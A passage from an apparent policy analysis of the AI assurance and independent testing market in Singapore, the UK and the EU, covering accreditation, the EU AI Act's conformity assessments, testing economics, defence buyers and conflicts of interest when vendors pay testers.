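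In the UK, as in Singapore, some of those helping to write the rules stand to gain from them, as people with the necessary expertise often do. BCS called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it took charge of a group that will consider registration, and BSI sells AI certificates. The UK handles this somewhat better than Singapore, because its core group includes a research institute that doesn't sell certificates, and industry representatives sit in a separate advisory group.

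### Is it too early for a profession?

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the question in *Going pro*. Lara Groves, a senior researcher there, said at the consortium's launch that the institute's research found a professionalised sector would help developers and deployers show that their systems are reliable, and would support outcomes "in the public interest".

Independence, which AI TAP's criteria leave out, is probably the best reason to professionalise early. A tester who refuses a vendor's request to drop an embarrassing result from a report may lose the client and possibly their job. A professional code gives the tester a rule to cite when refusing, and a professional register can strike off those who agree. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* welcomed the British plan's attention to independence, competence and ethics for this sort of reason.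 ICAEW is a body of chartered accountants whose own code rests on similar principles.

But accountancy also shows that qualifications guarantee little. Arthur Andersen employed qualified accountants when it approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The British code will be weaker than an accountant's, because it is voluntary and someone who breaks it can go on testing AI systems. An early skills framework may also favour what is easy to examine, such as knowledge of regulations, over the ability to design a test that finds faults. A code of conduct seems worth having now, since "don't hide results from the buyer" will still be good advice when testing methods have changed, but exams can wait until there is more agreement on the right answers.

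In the UK, accreditation has moved faster where a standard already existed. BSI (2025) reports that in November 2025 it became the first certifier UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. UKAS had earlier reported that six other certifiers were close to finishing the pilot and 12 more were applying. This supports DSIT's view that accreditation depends on standards. But accreditation for this standard does little to help a buyer who wants to know whether a product works.

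### The EU starts with the product

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company may put a high-risk AI system on the market. The assessment is a documented check that the system meets the law's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. High-risk systems include AI in some products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.

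For most of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, the vendor performs the assessment itself. Vendors of biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, must use an outside assessor unless they have followed official European standards or specifications. A national authority designates and supervises these assessors, called notified bodies, and the law requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. Medical devices that already need a notified body's approval will have their AI checked as part of the same procedure, so the X-ray reader would probably need an outside assessor.

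The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The standards vendors would use to comply were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### The same hiring tool in three markets

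Asenion tested an AI agent for recruitment in Singapore's Sandbox. Suppose its vendor wanted to sell it in Singapore, the UK and the EU. In Singapore, no general AI law would require the vendor to have the agent tested, but the vendor could hire an accredited firm and show buyers the results. Testing would also be voluntary in the UK, which has no professional register where buyers could check a tester's credentials. Only the EU would require an assessment, from December 2027, and the vendor could carry it out without an outside tester.

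That will disappoint anyone who hopes regulation will create steady work for independent testers. The public still has some protection, because a European vendor that does the assessment badly has broken the law, and authorities can investigate it. A Singaporean vendor that skips the test altogether has usually broken no law on AI testing. But European authorities may learn of a poor self-assessment only after the tool has rejected many applicants.

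The three also differ in whether they wait for standards before acting. Singapore accredits testers against its own guidelines while it promotes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (red teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The proposal builds on IMDA's earlier toolkits, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The UK wants more standards before it relies on accrediting testing firms, and the EU has delayed its law partly to wait for standards.

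Accrediting first seems right for a voluntary scheme. Singapore may approve some methods that turn out to be poor, but a one-year accreditation limits the damage, and the testers' experience can improve the standard. The EU has less freedom to do this because it can keep a product off the market, so vendors need to know in advance what they must achieve. But waiting will leave job applicants in Europe without these protections for 16 months longer than planned.

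Chin's published remarks on accreditation concern only Singapore's scheme, though she has also expressed hope for testing that crosses borders. At present, a European vendor could include Resaro's test results in the file for its own conformity assessment, but AI TAP accreditation would not allow Resaro to act as a notified body where the law requires one.

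## Can independent testing firms pay their way?

A testing firm needs paying customers as well as accreditation, and tests designed for one organisation are expensive. In the *Pathways* report, Partnership on AI and Resaro point out that large organisations can afford them and smaller ones usually can't, even though they are less able to absorb the cost of a failed AI system.

Reusing tests would lower the cost to each client. Suppose, for illustration, that building a test for one use, such as sorting chest X-rays, costs 100,000 and each run costs another 5,000. A single clinic would pay 105,000. Twenty clinics sharing the test would each pay 10,000, half towards building it and half for their own run.

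But somebody has to pay for the building work before the twenty clinics have signed up. A firm that builds the test at its own expense, charges 10,000 and finds only five clients will take in 50,000 and spend 125,000. The clients also have to be alike, because if the firm must repeat 40,000 worth of the building work for each clinic, perhaps to collect local images, the price for each of the twenty rises to 48,000. Resaro's legal research project, where generic test data wasn't good enough, suggests that specialised fields often need such repetition. Radiology may be more promising, since Resaro says its X-ray test laid the groundwork for a framework that health systems could reuse when buying similar programs.

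Low prices also require many customers. Built In's job advertisement *Senior AI Engineer* lists Resaro's staff as 17. If each employee cost 100,000 a year, again an invented figure, Resaro would need 1.7 million a year to pay them. That is about 16 tests at 105,000, or 170 at 10,000. Singapore's national testing programme had covered only 30 applications by May 2026, and many firms shared that work. Resaro has other work, but a business built on cheap shared tests would need a far larger market than the programme has provided.

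Chin's published remarks don't cover prices, revenue or who should pay. She does advise matching testing to each stage of a project, which would at least delay the largest testing bills.

### What Resaro can still sell

Resaro has offered ASQI for standardisation and given away the software that runs its tests. A competitor could use both and charge less, because it would have no development costs to recover. Resaro therefore needs to sell something that the free package lacks.

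Resaro's best product is probably test material that goes out of date. Its deepfake generator, Resaro Clarity, has more than 30 algorithms and receives quarterly updates, according to IMDA (2025). A detector that catches last year's fakes may miss this year's, so customers have a reason to keep paying. They can run Clarity on their own premises, which matters to armed forces that won't send data outside. Resaro can also charge for its Approved Intelligence Platform, which it used to test the German ministry's chatbot, and for experts who work out what to test.

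Resaro now describes its customers as defence, government and critical-infrastructure operators. In *Deepfake generation for benchmarking of detection systems*, Cap Vista, the investment arm of Singapore's defence technology agency, presents Resaro's deepfakes as test material for defence users. In Germany, Resaro has a joint programme with TUM Venture Labs, the Technical University of Munich's start-up centres, to assess start-ups' AI for possible military use. Resaro's Munich headquarters also brings it closer to German public buyers.

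In July 2026 Resaro (2026) offered German operators of critical infrastructure a paid trial. It set the fee so that public bodies can order the trial without a formal tender, under a law meant to speed up procurement. The customer receives graded test results, a resilience plan and a file of evidence for complying with the EU's AI Act. Resaro lists the kinds of system it has already tested in depth, including chatbots that search documents, object recognition and deepfake detectors, so it can presumably reuse much of its earlier work. This is a sensible way around slow procurement, but it does little for the small organisations Resaro mentions in its account of the cost problem. Many of its target customers are large enough to afford a bespoke test.

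Temasek funded Resaro before it had these customers. Chia (2025) recalled in *Investing in Trustworthy AI* that Temasek noticed the demand in 2019 and waited for the right time to act on it. Resaro was founded in 2023, according to Built In. Other testing start-ups have to persuade several investors. Validaitor, a German firm founded in 2022, combines automated testing with compliance software. Its lawyers, Osborne Clarke, say it raised money from corporate venture funds, a university and a regional seed fund.

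Temasek can also help Resaro find customers. It is the largest shareholder in Singapore Airlines, whose search assistant Resaro tested. The airline may well have chosen Resaro on merit, but the contract is weak evidence that companies without a link to Temasek will pay for testing. Resaro's work for the German ministry is better evidence.

Resaro doesn't publicize its revenue, and FounderNest, a directory of start-ups, lists its total funding as "not available". Company registers in Singapore and Germany may have more information. Outsiders can't tell from Resaro's publicity alone whether its fees cover its costs or Temasek is still making up the difference.

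### Defence buyers have money and secrets

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why Resaro finds this market attractive. The Imperial-backed study of British defence and security buyers drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. Mistakes here can lead to deaths or miscarriages of justice, and officials didn't want vendors to assess their own products. Some also thought that using outside testers would be cheaper than building new government test facilities, at least in the short term.

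Demand for outside testing varies widely within the sector. The intelligence agencies adopted AI before there were many outside testers, so they built their own teams and still use outsiders mainly for specialist tasks. The armed forces have fewer in-house skills, and several interviewees called outside help "critical". The police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and NPL subcontracted a private company.

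These are difficult customers for a small firm. Contracts are short, and a supplier may not know whether a project will continue past its pilot. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence won't arrive until 2027. Secrecy limits the work to people with security clearance, and police forces tend to go back to the few companies they have already vetted.

A start-up may also be unable to keep the intellectual property in a tool it develops for a defence client, which would prevent it from reusing the tool and spreading the cost over other clients. The customers most able to pay 105,000 may therefore make it hardest to bring the price down to 10,000. Secrecy also makes advertising harder. Resaro names defence among the fields where it has applied ASQI, but none of the cases in the *Pathways* report comes from defence.

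### How much of the market is independent testing?

The usual estimate of the British AI assurance market is £1.01 billion, which the consultancy Frontier Economics calculated for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). This figure is gross value added, roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other businesses, although ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) called it revenue.

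The estimate covers 524 suppliers, of which only 84 specialise in AI assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are organisations that use AI and assure it in-house. The estimate counts consulting and training as assurance, along with technical tools. The specialists contribute about £360 million, or £4.3 million each on average. Most are small, so a few larger firms probably account for much of the total. DSIT gives no separate figure for third-party testing.

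Narrower definitions produce much smaller numbers. DSIT put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161 in its 2025 roadmap. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 firms in the UK that protect AI systems from attack, 14 of them specialists. It reported a median headcount of 16, about the size of Resaro.

The forecasts are even less certain. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion for 2035, assuming that the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, at about 18% a year. DSIT's roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fall. It doesn't explain the calculation, which implies growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Even if the higher forecast comes true, independent testers could miss most of the growth, because the total includes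 developers' own assurance work.

Developers have an advantage over outside testers because they can see the training data and the model, while outsiders often have to negotiate for access. DSIT suggests that this helps explain why developers are the largest group of suppliers. Outside testers can offer independence instead. Members of the public told DSIT's researchers that they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive, but the public rarely commissions tests.

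Resaro also has to compete with accountants. ICAEW sees a "considerable opportunity" for them in AI assurance, and PwC's Singapore firm was among the first five firms that Singapore accredited. A large accountancy firm already knows the finance directors of potential clients and can use income from its other work to cover early losses. But it may not know much more about testing AI than a newcomer does. Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI told ICAEW that there were probably "more assurers trying to work out what they should be doing" than assuring AI tools. A specialist's best chance is to be better at the technical work in a way that buyers can recognise.

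### When the vendor pays

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid for the ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave top grades to many securities built from American mortgages that later collapsed. The agencies' models were poor, but they also had a reason to be generous, since a bank could take its business to a less demanding agency. An AI vendor that chooses and pays its own tester can likewise switch to a less demanding one.

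Testers face another conflict of interest when they also sell fixes. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, by the British regulators in the DRCF, found that many assurance providers offer to fix the weaknesses they find. A tester that designs the fix and then repeats the test is judging its own work. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem at Enron, where in 2000 it earned more from consulting and other services than from the audit. Resaro sells advice as well as tests, and its German trial includes a plan for improvement. There is no sign that this has affected its grades, but a customer that follows the plan would do well to have another firm run the next test.

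The simplest remedy is for the buyer to pay. Resaro's work for the ministry, the healthcare group and the airline fits this model, because each was testing a system it meant to use itself. A buyer may also want the system to pass, especially with a launch date weeks away, but it will have to use the system afterwards, even if it is bad.

If buyers pay for testing, however, twenty clinics may each pay for the same test, or nineteen may wait for one to pay and then ask for its results. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, and one common explanation for why that changed is that photocopiers let investors share the ratings without paying.

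Pooled funding deals with both problems. The clinics could pay into a common fund that chooses the tester and shares the results, which would also bring the price close to the 10,000 in the earlier example. Some experimental evidence supports taking the choice away from the tested party. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much pooled payment achieved by itself. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than rechecking a judgement about a chatbot.

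Published methods, such as Resaro's open-source test runner, let outsiders see how a tester calculates its scores, but they don't stop a vendor from commissioning three tests and publishing only the best result. An accreditor could prevent this by requiring firms to register each test before it starts and give buyers the result, but AI TAP's published criteria don't require this.

### What public support can do

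Frontier Economics names "positive externalities" among the barriers to growth, meaning that people who don't pay for a test also benefit from it. Patients gain when a clinic tests its X-ray program, and so do other clinics if they learn the result. That is a good argument for public funding. Singapore's free accreditation and introductions to clients save a small firm money, but the firm earns revenue only if those clients buy.

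The UK has promised £11 million through its AI Assurance Innovation Fund, but it isn't clear how much will reach testing firms. In January 2026 NPL announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it called a "cornerstone" of the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described the centre as part of the £11 million. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the centre's value as £10.5 million before tax over four years. If all of that comes from the fund, about £500,000 would be left for anyone else. The government had planned to take applications from spring 2026, but in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

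The centre may be more useful than a series of small grants. It is meant to help start-ups develop and pilot their tools, and it could also produce test methods and reference data that every firm could use. In the X-ray example, the public would then pay part of the 100,000 once, and even a clinic with no partners could buy a test for much less.

AI TAP's check on applicants' finances could work against small firms. The check is useful because a buyer that wants to repeat a test after every update needs the tester to stay in business. But a new firm with excellent engineers and six months of cash might fail it, while a weaker firm with a rich owner passes. Resaro, which has Temasek's backing, is unlikely to have this problem. The AI Verify Foundation could let new firms qualify by agreeing to give clients their test data and records if they close, so that another tester could continue the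 work.
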